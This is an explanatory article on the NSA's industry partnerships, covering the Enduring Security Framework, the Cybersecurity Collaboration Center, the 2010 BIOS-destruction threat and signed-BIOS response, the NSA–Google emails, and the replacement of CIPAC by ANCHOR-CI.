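# The NSA's partnerships with industry, from the Enduring Security Framework to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center

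## What are the NSA's industry forums, and why does an intelligence agency run them?

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War), intercepts foreign communications and makes the codes that protect American ones. Since 2008 it has helped run standing partnerships in which company executives and engineers work with intelligence officials to defend computer networks against cyberattacks by foreign states. The oldest is the Enduring Security Framework (ESF), a working group of government agencies and selected companies. The Cybersecurity Collaboration Center (CCC), which followed in 2020, exchanges threat information with companies and gives defense contractors free security services. The AI Security Center began in 2023 as a branch of the CCC.

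The NSA does this work partly because of the systems it has to protect and partly because of what it can and cannot see. A spy agency is not an obvious choice for the job, since the United States has a civilian agency for cyber defense, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and companies have reasons to keep their distance from an organization that also helps to break into computers.

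### Two missions

The NSA's mission page, *Mission & Combat Support*, lists the agency's two main lines of work as signals intelligence, which is gathering intelligence from foreign communications and electronic systems, and cybersecurity, which is protecting US systems. The page also says that the NSA "enables computer network operations". These include intrusions into foreign networks, which conflict with the agency's protective work.

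The pairing is as old as the agency. *Under the Radar* (Landau, 2014), a history of the NSA's work on private communications, explains that the NSA had to care about the security of commercial lines because the US government has no communications network of its own and sends its messages over them. In the 1960s officials learned that the Soviet Union was picking up government telephone calls from microwave links, which carry calls between towers by radio, so anyone with a well-placed antenna can overhear them. By the early 1970s Soviet intelligence was also targeting defense contractors, including Grumman, General Electric and IBM.

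President Ford ordered protection for contractors that handled classified or sensitive information, and wanted secure microwave links across the country. The Carter administration balked at the cost, and at giving the Defense Department control over private communications. It settled for securing the contractors, for whom the NSA developed special telephones (the first model cost $35,000). The NSA did sometimes warn other companies, as when it told IBM that Soviet agents were listening to its executives, but Landau notes that such warnings were not part of the agency's role. That compromise partly survives, since the NSA is still responsible for contractors but mostly not for other companies.

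The NSA's protective mission today centers on national security systems, a category defined by law. The statutory definition, reproduced in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary (NIST's *national security system*), covers government systems that hold classified information, involve intelligence or codes, command military forces, form part of a weapon, or are critical to a military or intelligence mission. It includes systems that contractors run for agencies, but a payroll or logistics system does not qualify merely because a mission depends on it.

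The NSA's director oversees the protection of these systems as their "National Manager". The current authority for this role is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which replaced a 1990 directive and a 2022 memorandum. It lets the director issue an emergency directive to the head of any agency whose national security systems face a substantial threat, including systems that someone else operates for the agency. In its yearly cybersecurity review, the NSA (2024) reported eight emergency directives in one fiscal year.

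The defense industrial base consists of the companies that design, make or supply what the US military uses. The NSA counts more than 100,000 of them, from large aircraft manufacturers to small machine shops. Much of what a foreign state would like to steal from them, such as drawings, test results or supplier lists, is sensitive but unclassified and sits on a company's own office network. Such a network is not ordinarily a national security system, so the emergency power does not cover it. The NSA still lists the defense industrial base among the things it defends. Because it cannot give these companies orders, it has to offer them something they want.

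### What each side cannot see

The agency's other difficulty is that law and policy bar it from monitoring networks inside the United States. "We can't see all the dots," General Paul Nakasone, who until early 2024 led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's command for computer network operations, told Congress in March 2021. Breaking Defense's *Nakasone Warns Adversaries Hack Unseen In US* (2021) gives his account of the method. A foreign attacker rents capacity from an American internet provider, attacks from there, and shuts the operation down before investigators can get a warrant. Even if the NSA has followed the attacker abroad, it can't monitor the American network, and the FBI can do so only with legal process, which takes time.

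He had two recent cases in mind. In the SolarWinds campaign, intruders got into government and company networks through widely used network software. In the other case, attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server. Microsoft and the chief executive of the security firm FireEye both reported that the attackers had worked partly from leased servers in US data centers.

Companies, by contrast, can see an odd login or an unfamiliar program on their own machines, but seldom who is behind it or where else the same group is at work. The NSA learned of the SolarWinds breach in roughly this way. In *A Front Row View of the NSA* (2023), an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, Nakasone recalled that the founder of Mandiant, FireEye's investigations business, had visited the agency the Tuesday before Thanksgiving to discuss what he was seeing.

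These visits are voluntary, and companies have reasons to avoid them. Breaking Defense lists legal liability, future regulation, brand damage, lost revenue, and the distrust that remained after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, exposed the agency's surveillance in 2013.

Nakasone told Congress the following month that he was not asking for the power to watch domestic networks, which would have been one way to address the blind spots. Nextgov's *No Domestic Surveillance Authorities Needed, NSA Director Reiterates* (2021) reports that he and other intelligence leaders, including the FBI director, presented partnerships with companies as the main answer. The forums are therefore in part a substitute for a surveillance power the NSA lacks, and they can fill the gap only as far as companies choose to share information.

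### Why secrecy gets in the way, and how an indicator gets around it

Even when both sides are willing to share information, much of what the NSA knows is classified. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 14 federal agencies and seven outside bodies what hindered the sharing of threat information. Six problems were each named by at least a third of them. The most common were limited sharing of classified or sensitive information and a shortage of money, each named by 13 of the 21, according to MSSP Alert, a trade publication. Ten complained that information arrived too late. These are complaints rather than measurements, though they come from both senders and recipients.

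In the CSIS interview, Nakasone said that many things are secret because of how the agency obtained them, not because of what they are. If that is right, the agency can often share a fact without revealing its source. The easiest facts to share this way are indicators of compromise, technical traces that show an attacker's presence. One kind is a malicious domain name. Another is a file's fingerprint, a short string that a program computes from the file's contents, so identical copies always have the same string.

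In a hypothetical case, NSA analysts are reading a foreign hacking group's messages and find the domain the group uses to control computers it has hacked. The message containing it is top secret, since anyone who saw it could work out whose account the NSA was reading. The domain name alone reveals little, because a security firm might have found it on a customer's network. So the NSA sends only the name to a company that makes submarine valves. An engineer there searches the company's records of outgoing connections and finds two computers that have been contacting the domain. She disconnects them, finds the program responsible and sends its fingerprint to the NSA. The agency now knows of a victim and a tool that it could not have found through its foreign surveillance, other contractors can search for the same file, and nobody outside the agency has learned about the account.

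This doesn't always work. If the group has mentioned the domain in only one message and hasn't used it yet, blocking it would warn them that someone is reading their mail, so the agency may prefer to wait. The group can also register a new domain the same afternoon. The engineer can't tell from the name alone who the attackers are or how worried she should be. Stripping out the classified details also isn't routine everywhere in government. In a 2025 review, the GAO still listed as planned CISA's effort to make it easier to release the unclassified parts of indicators held in classified systems.

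### The three bodies

The ESF is the most formal of the three. Its sponsors, the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, pledged their support in 2008, and the NSA serves as its secretariat. In its booklet, the Enduring Security Framework (2024) describes three levels. At the top, the two deputy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and company chief executives set the direction. Below them, the directors of the NSA and CISA meet chief technology officers and choose problems with a clear intended result. Working panels of specialists then study one problem each and write recommendations. The companies, a few dozen at most, come from information technology, communications and defense.

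The Cybersecurity Collaboration Center (CCC) is part of the NSA, not a committee of agencies. It occupies an unclassified building outside the agency's gates, so that company staff can talk to NSA analysts without entering a secret facility. According to an earlier version of its web page, its purpose is to combine intelligence leads with companies' commercial data to identify attackers, and the NSA lists shared indicators of compromise among the results. The CCC works on analysis with large contractors and the technology firms that serve them. According to the NSA, it also offers free services, such as a filter against malicious domains, to any company that has a Defense Department contract or access to the department's non-public information.

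The AI Security Center is part of the CCC. Nakasone announced it in September 2023, as Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) reported. According to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, it was to bring together the agency's scattered AI security work and become the focal point for best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks. Its first guidance, in 2024, was for organisations that run AI systems built by others. The agency has since renamed the center, but its subject has changed little. NSA's current page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, defines the task as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which is close to how the agency described AI security in 2024.

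These bodies use three different formats. A briefing for executives explains who is attacking and why the company should spend money on the problem, which an indicator stripped of context can't do. It is meant to help them make a decision, so the technical detail can wait. A working panel produces written advice about a threat, which is slow. Going by the dates in the Enduring Security Framework (ESF) booklet, a panel on network attacks and destructive malware took eight months in 2012, and one on the risks of outsourced network services took three years. A security service runs continuously and requires much less of the company. The domain filter checks every address that a contractor's computers look up against the NSA's lists, even if nobody at the firm has ever attended a meeting or read a paper. That suits a machine shop with no security staff, but it does nothing to persuade a large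 software company to redesign a product, which is closer to the ESF's purpose.

### How the NSA's role differs from CISA's

The NSA and CISA divide their work mainly by whose networks are at stake. In its strategic plan, CISA (2025) takes responsibility for the networks of the civilian federal government and the country's critical infrastructure. The GAO found that CISA and the FBI each share threat information with all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, while the other 12 agencies that share it do so with particular sectors.

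Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divides responsibility the same way. It leaves the defense of national security systems to an interagency committee on which the NSA's director has a seat, and the defense of civilian federal systems to CISA. CISA must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. Under the White House memorandum of June 2026, CISA's director can only nominate an adviser to the interagency committee's members. A town's water utility would therefore turn to CISA for help, while a company that makes submarine valves would turn to the NSA.

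Many companies are both critical infrastructure and defense suppliers, such as a telephone company that carries military traffic. This overlap is one reason both directors sit in the ESF. The agencies also publish together. In 2024, CISA led a warning with the NSA and FBI about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that had broken into US infrastructure networks.

The case against having CISA run the forums alone rests on the NSA's expertise and intelligence. CISA has no signals intelligence mission, so it depends on others to learn what foreign services are planning. Nakasone, speaking for his own agency, told the CSIS audience that companies talk to the NSA because of its intelligence from abroad and because they reach its experts directly rather than someone taking notes for them. Landau, who was not speaking for the NSA, judged that it was the only government agency with the expertise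 to help when intruders broke into Google around the end of 2009. But Congress did not create CISA until 2018, so her judgement doesn't show which agency should do the work now. The argument from intelligence holds up better today, but it shows only that the NSA must supply the information, which CISA could in principle pass on to companies.

### Main dates

- **October 2008:** The three sponsors sign the letter of intent for the ESF.
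- **2019:** The NSA sets up a Cybersecurity Directorate to integrate its protective work.
- **2020:** The CCC opens, with a single partner company.
- **May 2021:** The ESF publishes its first paper under its own name, on threats to 5G mobile networks.
- **September 2023:** The NSA announces the AI Security Center.
- **March 2025:** The Trump administration abruptly ends the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), the legal umbrella for the ESF's private meetings, as Smart Cities Dive reported.
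- **June 2026:** Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA's director the decision on which AI models count as "covered frontier models", meaning those whose hacking ability passes a set threshold.
- **July 2026:** The Department of Homeland Security replaces CIPAC with ANCHOR-CI, a system of councils that CISA will manage, according to CyberScoop.

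## How did the Enduring Security Framework begin, and what did its secret briefings achieve?

The ESF grew out of concern about foreign ownership of American companies more than concern about hacking. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a panel of government departments, reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks, and by 2008 its work was causing growing concern. Gordon England, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, had also been holding informal roundtables with industry. The ESF's own history, a 2024 booklet on CISA's website, gives this as the background to October 2008, when the NSA was tasked with setting up a working group with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The Deputy Secretary of Defense hosted the first meeting of executives in January 2009, so some accounts date the ESF to 2008 and others to 2009.

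The group's first project fits this origin. Until December 2009, the group studied how the United States could keep building state-of-the-art supercomputers fast enough to compete, a question of industrial strength that has little to do with intruders.

By 2010 officials were talking mostly about intruders. England's successor, Lynn (2010), described in *Defending a New Domain* how a foreign intelligence agency had used a flash drive to get malicious code onto classified military networks in 2008. He also warned that someone could build hidden "backdoors" into computer chips before the Pentagon bought them. This risk linked concerns about ownership and hacking, since a state with influence over a chip factory has no need to break in later. In the same article, published in Foreign Affairs, Lynn told the public that the ESF existed and that chief executives met senior officials through it,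 but he did not indicate what they discussed.

### How a problem moves through the three tiers

The ESF's three levels have formal names. The deputy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the chief executives jointly lead the Executive Steering Group, which hands objectives down to the Operations Group, led by the agency directors and chief technology officers. That group in turn supervises the specialists on the Working Panels. (This is the recent line-up, since CISA dates only from 2018.)

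A panel can't commit a company to anything, so its recommendations then have to go back up to the chief executives for approval. General Keith Alexander, who then led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, discussed an invitation to a meeting for this purpose with Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, in emails that the NSA later released under freedom-of-information law (Schmidt and Alexander, 2012). Alexander explained that once the engineers on a project had agreed on what to do, officials scheduled a classified briefing for the chief executives of the key companies. The officials described the threats they believed the companies could reduce and asked for a commitment to go ahead. The executives had to attend in person because the information was secret.

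The group has stayed small. A chart in the ESF booklet has five company counts and five years. If the counts rose each year listed, the group had 13 companies in 2010, 17 in 2014, 18 in 2018, 28 in 2021 and 34 in 2023. That order fits the booklet's statements that membership almost tripled (34 is about 2.6 times 13) and that communications companies joined in 2021, the year of the largest jump. Alexander, however, told Schmidt that 18 chief executives had launched the effort with the deputy secretaries. Some companies may have dropped out early, or some executives at the launch may not have brought their companies into the group.

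### Inside the briefings

The fullest public account of the briefings is GBH's *Cyber Briefings Scare the Bejeezus Out of CEOs* (2012), the text of an NPR radio report from that May. Executives came to Washington two or three times a year and received one-day top-secret clearances. Officials then told them about attack tools, including some that the NSA and Cyber Command had developed for use against other countries. Governments don't normally discuss such tools with company executives. Alexander had hinted at the reasoning in Senate testimony that March, which was that if American specialists can do something, clever people elsewhere probably can too.

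At a session in spring 2010, officials made an announcement aimed at the heads of companies such as Dell and Hewlett-Packard (HP), saying, "We can turn your computer into a brick." According to several of NPR's sources, the claim came from research into a design flaw in American computers. An attacker could replace a machine's firmware, the low-level software that tells the hardware how to work, and leave the machine useless. The manufacturers knew about the flaw but hadn't realized that an attacker could get into a machine and destroy it that way. After the meeting they ordered changes to their computers, and NPR reported that no damage had occurred.

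Two people who attended told NPR that the executives had found the briefing sobering. Richard Bejtlich, chief security officer of the security firm Mandiant, knew of one chief executive for whom a talk with Alexander had been "a life-changing experience". It is hard to judge from these accounts how far the briefings changed minds, because Bejtlich was passing on someone else's experience, and people who describe a secret meeting to a reporter may well be those who think it went well. Mike McConnell, a former Director of National Intelligence, saw a different problem, which was that only a few executives had the alarming information and the government still had no way to give it to the rest of American business in unclassified form and in time to use it.

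What the manufacturers did next is better evidence, because outsiders can examine the computers.

### How to destroy a computer through its BIOS

This firmware was the BIOS (Basic Input/Output System), the first software that a computer's main processor runs at startup. It tests the hardware, finds the disk and starts the operating system, such as Windows. Cooper, Polk and colleagues (2011) explain in *BIOS Protection Guidelines*, a NIST manual, why attackers target it. The BIOS is stored in a separate memory chip that keeps its contents when the power is off, so malicious code there survives a new operating system and even a new disk. Antivirus software can't reliably find this code because the BIOS has control before the antivirus program starts.

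Those advantages matter to a spy, who wants to stay hidden. Destroying the machine is simpler, since the attacker only has to overwrite the chip with garbage. The next time the owner presses the power button, the processor finds no usable startup instructions and never reaches the disk. Reinstalling Windows won't help, because the computer can't run the installer.

Cooper and colleagues call this a "permanent denial of service", although the damage can be repaired in some cases. Some computers carry a backup copy of the BIOS, and a technician can sometimes take out the chip and reprogram it on another machine. These remedies would be of little help to an office with ten thousand dead laptops.

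An earlier virus, CIH, also called Chernobyl, had tried in 1998 to overwrite the BIOS on computers with one widely used chipset. In 2011 it was still the only publicly known BIOS malware to have infected a significant number of machines. Such attacks were rare partly because BIOS code differed from model to model, so an attacker had to write for a particular target. Cooper and colleagues warned that manufacturers were moving to a common specification, UEFI, which could make widespread attacks easier.

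### What the chip and computer makers had to change

A Working Panel took up the problem in September 2010 and finished in June 2011. Alexander named the main participants as the chipmakers Intel and AMD, the computer makers HP and Dell, and Microsoft. According to the ESF booklet, the panel wrote requirements for securing the BIOS of personal computers and servers, dealt with the firmware on add-in cards and network devices, and developed ways for a machine to report whether its firmware was intact. In his email, Alexander described an 18-month effort that companies had completed by mid-2012, so they probably took about a year after the panel finished to put the requirements into products.

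The ESF did not publish its requirements. The closest public equivalent is the NIST manual, which centers on signed updates. The manufacturer keeps a secret number called a private key, and every computer stores a matching public key in a protected place. When the manufacturer finishes a new BIOS, it computes the file's fingerprint and uses the private key to turn this into a signature. A computer that receives the update computes the fingerprint again and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If an attacker has changed even one byte, the fingerprint won't match and the computer rejects the update. The attacker can't make a new signature without the private key, so the computer rejects a fake update even if the user clicks "yes" to install it.

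To stop malware from skipping the check and writing straight to the chip, the manual also requires a lock on the BIOS memory, preferably enforced by hardware, that opens only for an update that has passed the check. No other component in the machine may be able to bypass the lock. A computer maker can't easily add this on its own, which is presumably why Intel and AMD took part. The manual also recommends that the computer refuse to return to an older BIOS without authorization, because an old version still has a genuine signature, along with any flaws it had.

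Signing updates does not stop someone who tampers with a computer before delivery or has physical access to it. It also fails if the programmers make a mistake. Cooper and colleagues describe researchers who had already beaten a BIOS that accepted only signed updates in 2009, by exploiting a part of the update package that the signature didn't cover. Schneier on Security's *BIOS Hacking* (2015) quotes a Wired report on a team that got past the protections and planted its own code, helped by flaws in code that many BIOSes share. Signing still made attacks harder, and it would certainly have stopped a crude fake update.

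### Did the ESF write NIST's guidelines?

NIST published its manual in April 2011, two months before the ESF panel finished, on the same subject and for the same manufacturers. The manual's acknowledgments don't mention the ESF or the NSA, so they give no evidence that the two were one project. The only person named there drew a diagram that the manual adapts. The others are unnamed colleagues and people who commented on the draft.

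The later documents are closer to the ESF's work. *BIOS Integrity Measurement Guidelines* (Regenscheid and Scarfone, 2011), a December 2011 draft that NIST retired in 2024 without finalizing, describes how a computer could detect and report changes to its BIOS. This closely resembles the "firmware integrity reporting" in the ESF's description of its own project. In *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers*, Regenscheid (2014) thanked four NSA employees by name for "substantial contributions", together with specialists from AMD, Cisco, Dell, IBM and Intel. AMD, Dell and Intel are also on Alexander's list.

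So NSA staff and at least three of the ESF's companies helped with NIST's server guidelines. The acknowledgments don't show whether they did so as an ESF panel or simply as people who knew the subject. It may matter that the ESF takes credit in its booklet for guidance to NIST on software development in 2022, but not for any on the BIOS.

The government then used its purchasing power. NSA's *Deploying Signed BIOSes to Enterprise Client Systems* (2012), a guide for system administrators, records that the Defense Department and DHS had told their buyers to require NIST-compliant BIOSes in new computers wherever practical. By November 2012 Dell and HP were shipping business computers with signed BIOSes installed, and Samsung had started to. Only Dell and HP offered signed BIOSes for older machines, and on the older Dell models the check stayed off until an administrator switched it on. NIST's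 manual later became the basis of an international standard, ISO/IEC's *BIOS Protection Guidelines* (2015).

These protections addressed a real threat. The NSA guide mentions Mebromi, malware from 2011 that installed a malicious BIOS on infected computers and that a signed BIOS would have blocked.

The number of computers involved is much less certain. Anne Neuberger, the ESF's first chief, wrote in the booklet that the project had protected "millions of laptops, computers, and servers". *A Public, Private War* (Reiber, 2024) puts the number at hundreds of thousands. Reiber, a former Pentagon official, finished the study in 2019 after interviewing more than twenty government and industry leaders. The two may have counted different things, such as existing machines that received a patch and all the machines that manufacturers later sold. Neither gave a method, so it would be unwise to rely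 on either figure.

It is also unclear how much would have happened without the briefings. Researchers had been demonstrating BIOS attacks at conferences since 2006, and at least one BIOS already checked signatures by 2009. The best argument for the ESF is NPR's report, based mostly on anonymous sources, that manufacturers had known about the flaw and left it alone until the 2010 briefing. If so, the briefing probably brought the fix forward, perhaps by years.

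### The "BIOS plot" on television

In December 2013, six months after Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance, the agency gave a much more dramatic version when it let the CBS program 60 Minutes into its headquarters. In the broadcast, CBS News' *NSA speaks out on Snowden, spying* (2013), Debora Plunkett, who ran the agency's defensive side, said one of her analysts had seen that a foreign state intended to develop and use a capability to destroy computers. CBS explained that the attack would have been disguised as a software update, and that the NSA and computer manufacturers had fixed the vulnerability. Plunkett believed the attack would have worked and "could literally take down the U.S. economy."

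Plunkett did not name the country, but CBS identified it as China, citing unnamed security experts who had been briefed on the operation. CBS News's preview of the program reported a secret weapon engineered in China, although Plunkett had said on air only that there was an intention to develop one. The correspondent, John Miller, told viewers that he had once worked for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, but not that this office was one of the ESF's three sponsors.

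InformationWeek's *NSA's Malware Heroics Questioned By Security Experts* reported a tepid response from security specialists, and Graham Cluley's *NSA claims it thwarted BIOS malware plot* called the claim nonsense. The most detailed criticism came from the researcher Robert Graham, in Errata Security's *How we know the 60 Minutes NSA interview was crap* (2013). He pointed out that the program gave no technical details beyond explaining what a BIOS is, and that any malware could wipe one. He also noticed that nobody from the NSA explicitly said the agency had foiled an attack. In his view, everything in the broadcast would also be consistent with an analyst reading some boasting on a Chinese hacking forum and writing to Dell and HP about it. He allowed that some real event probably lay behind the story.

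His forum theory looks too dismissive. NPR reported the "brick" briefing and the repairs in 2012, a year before Snowden's leaks, so the NSA did not invent the episode to rescue its reputation. Alexander's email to Schmidt, which he did not write for publication, also refers to a project to secure the BIOS against a threat. But neither source describes a plot. In NPR's account, the episode began with research into a flaw, and the adversary was hypothetical. According to Reiber, US intelligence found that China had discovered the vulnerability. That goes further than NPR's account but falls well short of a plan to wreck the world's computers.

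Another objection rests on a notice the NSA sent Congress, dated two days before the broadcast, of the classified information it had authorized for disclosure. emptywheel's *Did NSA Just Reveal Its China BIOS Story Was Made Up?* (2017) points out that the readable parts of the notice don't mention a BIOS plot. This is weak evidence that the plot was invented, because parts of the notice are redacted and a vague entry on government efforts against cyberthreats could cover the plot. The same blog argued in 2013 that China would never destroy an economy on which its own people depended. That is a fair argument against an attack in peacetime, but states also build weapons for wars they hope to avoid, and the NSA would have worried about a capability held in reserve too.

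The most useful document is *BIOS Threats* (2019), a page from Intellipedia, the internal wiki that US intelligence agencies share. The Intercept published the March 2012 version of the page in 2019. It cites several classified reports from 2010, including one on a probable contractor to the Chinese military and a Defense Intelligence Agency article called "BIOS: China's Covert Cyber Capability". This supports the claim that US intelligence was watching Chinese work on the BIOS just as the ESF panel began. But the page describes the Chinese military as interested in stealthier and longer-lasting spying. It doesn't mention mass destruction, although the title of the report on the contractor refers to the development of "network attack capabilities".

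An implant meant for spying can be hard to tell from one meant for destruction. According to Intellipedia, the spying kind is more difficult to make, and without exact knowledge of the target computer it will probably just stop the machine from starting. An analyst who found a half-finished Chinese BIOS tool in 2010 might reasonably have taken it for either. Intellipedia leaned toward spying, while Plunkett described a weapon on television. The NIST manual gives good reason to doubt the scale she suggested, since BIOS attacks at that time generally had to be written for particular models.

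Documents therefore establish the project, its main companies, the signed BIOSes and American concern about Chinese work in the area. Only officials' statements support the claims that a foreign state meant to destroy computers on a large scale, that the attack would have succeeded and that the NSA stopped it in time.

### Google and the mobile phone project

The ESF's next large project was about phones. Employees were starting to read work email on their own devices, and the panel, which ran from June 2011 to April 2013, wrote security requirements for connecting those devices to a company's network. A phone had to be able to show that nobody had altered its software, protect the data stored on it and keep work data separate from everything else. In his email, Alexander named Google, Apple and Microsoft as the main participants and wrote that they had recently agreed on a set of core principles.

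Alexander invited Schmidt, Google's chairman, to a four-hour meeting on this subject, to be held in August 2012 at a secure facility near San Jose airport. He wanted Schmidt there because Google would have to help build and deploy whatever the group settled on. Schmidt replied the same day that he would be on the east coast and couldn't come.

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, had attended earlier sessions. In December 2011 Alexander wrote to thank him for the work of three Google employees, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. He called Brin "a key member of the Defense Industrial Base" and said he looked forward to seeing him in January at the Executive Steering Group, which was due to review the year's achievements and set targets for 2012. Brin replied that he was looking forward to it and gave him a better email address.

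When the emails came out in 2014, Leopold wrote in *Emails Reveal Close Google Relationship with NSA* (2014) that they suggested a far cozier relationship than technology executives had implied after the Snowden disclosures. In *Correspondence Between the NSA and Google Leaked* (Schneier on Security, 2014), the security expert Bruce Schneier found no proof of wrongdoing and thought the article made too much of the messages, but he agreed that they showed closer ties than either side had admitted. His reading seems right. In these exchanges Alexander asks for help making products more secure, and customers' data doesn't come up. But the emails do show the head of an intelligence agency personally cultivating Google's leaders, and they became public only because someone filed a request for them.

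### The other projects up to 2019

The ESF released nothing under its own name until 2021, so the only public description of most of its early work is a line or two in the booklet.

| Dates | Subject | Stated result |
|---|---|---|
| Feb–Oct 2012 | Network attacks and destructive malware | Faster adoption of commercial defenses |
| Aug 2013–Sep 2016 | Resilience against destructive malware | Guidance and requirements for withstanding an intrusion and recovering quickly |
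| Dec 2015–Dec 2018 | Outsourced network services | A tool for assessing the risks |
| March 2016 (single date) | Insider threats | Use of large-scale data analysis to detect attacks by insiders |
| Mar 2017–Dec 2019 | Suppliers of software, products and virtualized services | Ways for government and companies to handle high-risk cases together |
| Sep 2017–Dec 2019 | Accurate time signals | Guidance on keeping computer clocks reliable |

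These entries describe what the panels wrote, but they don't show whether any company changed a product as a result. For the BIOS project, anyone can check this by trying to install an unsigned update.

Reiber concluded that since the BIOS project the ESF had not focused on preparing for the most serious attacks, such as those a country might face in a war. He interviewed several participating companies, and each wanted to plan for such attacks with the government, either in the ESF or in a similar group. He thought the ESF was the natural place to start because it was already classified and included the right companies, and he recommended that the government appoint a suitable leader for the task.

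## Who may join, and what legal protection do members have?

Companies join the ESF by invitation, and until 2025 a company normally had to belong to a sector coordinating council to become a full member. Each council consists of companies and trade associations from one industry, which run it and use it to advise the government. NSA's *Enduring Security Framework (ESF)* lists the councils for information technology, communications and the defense industrial base among the bodies that chartered the group. A software company that made nothing for the military could therefore take part through the information technology council.

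The ESF met under the legal framework of CIPAC, which governed who could join. DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022) let each council set its own membership criteria but barred it from making fees a condition. A working group that drew on several industries, as the ESF did, also needed its own charter with membership criteria, so belonging to a council didn't guarantee a place in the group. A company outside the councils could attend as an invited expert but had no say in what the group recommended. For example, a small firm that specialized in finding flaws in computer chips could explain how they worked to a panel studying them.

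Company members had to sign an acknowledgment of the rules every year. They could not share what they learned with the public or the press without written permission, or use it for their own benefit. They also could not use the meetings to pursue government contracts. That rule mattered in the ESF because defense contractors sell to the department they were advising, and early knowledge of the Pentagon's concerns would help them win contracts. A company that broke the contracts rule could lose its place on its industry's council as well, according to CISA's (2024) answers to common questions about CIPAC.

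A company can use the CCC's free services if it has a Defense Department contract or access to the department's non-public information. It doesn't need an invitation or council membership. The access rule helps small suppliers. A firm that makes submarine valves may have no contract with the department, but it qualifies if a shipyard sends it the department's drawings. Large technology firms can also work with the CCC's analysts because they supply the contractors' software and networks, even if they build nothing for the military.

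### Why the ESF could meet in private

The Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law, would normally apply to a group like the ESF. It covers any committee or working group that a federal agency uses to get advice or recommendations from outsiders. The agency must choose a balanced membership, announce each meeting in the Federal Register (the government's official journal), open the meetings to the public and give people access to the papers. These rules make it harder for an industry to steer policy in secret, but they would be unworkable for a group that discusses unrepaired flaws in American computers, because a foreign intelligence officer could attend.

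Congress had authorized the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up advisory committees exempt from the act. DHS used this authority to create CIPAC in March 2006, and by 2016 a department list, *Cross Sector Working Groups*, included the ESF. The exemption let officials meet companies at short notice without announcing the meetings publicly, and choose members for their expertise without having to balance the membership.

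Only some meetings needed the exemption. According to CISA's answers, the act applies when officials regularly meet the same outsiders to get advice the group has agreed on, but not when a meeting is held only to give information. An NSA officer can tell twenty chief executives about a Chinese hacking group without any exemption. If she asks the same twenty every few months to agree on what the government should do about it, she is probably running an advisory committee. The ESF's secret briefings might therefore have been lawful without the exemption, but its working panels needed it because they wrote joint recommendations.

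Despite the exemption, the group's records remained subject to the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can ask an agency for documents. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA official calls the belief that the exemption shielded them "a common misconception". The charter required CISA to keep a record of every meeting, including working group meetings, with the names and employers of those present, the subjects discussed and any recommendations. An agency can still withhold classified material, trade secrets and its internal deliberations, which would probably cover much of an ESF file, but withholding the whole file would be harder to justify.

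CISA also published agendas, but they contain little information. Its *Cross-Sector Enduring Security Framework Working Group Agenda* (2024), for the afternoon of October 29, 2024, a week before the presidential election, lists no companies. The topics include "Election Security", "Industry Partnership to Solve Tradecraft" and encryption that could withstand quantum computers, followed by panel updates and a closed executive session.

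### What happened when CIPAC ended

DHS terminated CIPAC in March 2025, along with other advisory bodies that the law didn't require it to keep. Axios' *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust* quotes a department spokesperson who said the aim was to "eliminate redundancies" and reduce waste. Some people in industry welcomed the decision. Larry Clinton, president of the trade group Internet Security Alliance, thought CIPAC's structure was fundamentally flawed and was glad the department was making way for something better.

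Most of the reaction was less positive. In a letter published by GPA Midstream (2025), energy trade associations asked the government for an alternative that would keep the exemption from open meetings. The oil and natural gas industry then stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government until DHS restored legal protections, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. Smart Cities Dive reports that representatives of several sectors told reporters they had also stopped discussing some sensitive subjects with officials.

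These accounts are believable, but they come mostly from people who wanted CIPAC back, and nobody measured how much sharing fell. They also don't show what happened in the ESF's three industries. Some contact between government and industry continued. Axios's industry source said a regular call between representatives of different sectors went ahead as usual that month. The CCC also stayed open. It needed CIPAC much less than the ESF did, because it could exchange indicators with one company at a time without seeking a group's agreed advice.

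### ANCHOR-CI and the power to choose members

The replacement arrived on July 1, 2026, about sixteen months later. ANCHOR-CI has the same exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, as CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* confirms by quoting the official notice. It allows four kinds of council:

- Sector councils each cover one part of the country's infrastructure, such as energy or water.
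- Cross-sector councils deal with threats that affect several sectors at once.
- Industry councils are for businesses that serve many sectors and don't fit neatly into one. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, an analysis by the former CISA official Kelly Rae Murray, mentions cloud providers, data center operators and "advanced technology firms" as businesses that have lacked a natural home.
- Regional councils bring together companies and officials from one part of the country.

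The larger change is in who picks the members. Under CIPAC, the industry councils chose their own members, and a federal agency only had to confirm each year that the membership was balanced. Under ANCHOR-CI, CISA's director approves every member and can also appoint or remove them. The agencies responsible for each sector can only recommend people.

Supporters have a reasonable complaint about the old system. The former official in CyberScoop, who worked with the sector councils for more than a decade, found that their membership could stagnate, newcomers faced barriers and the councils' advice varied in quality. The councils were also divided by industry, although a flaw in one cloud service can affect hospitals, pipelines and water utilities on the same day. FDD's brief adds that CISA might be able to assemble the right people quickly in an emergency if it doesn't have to wait for each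 industry to agree on its representatives.

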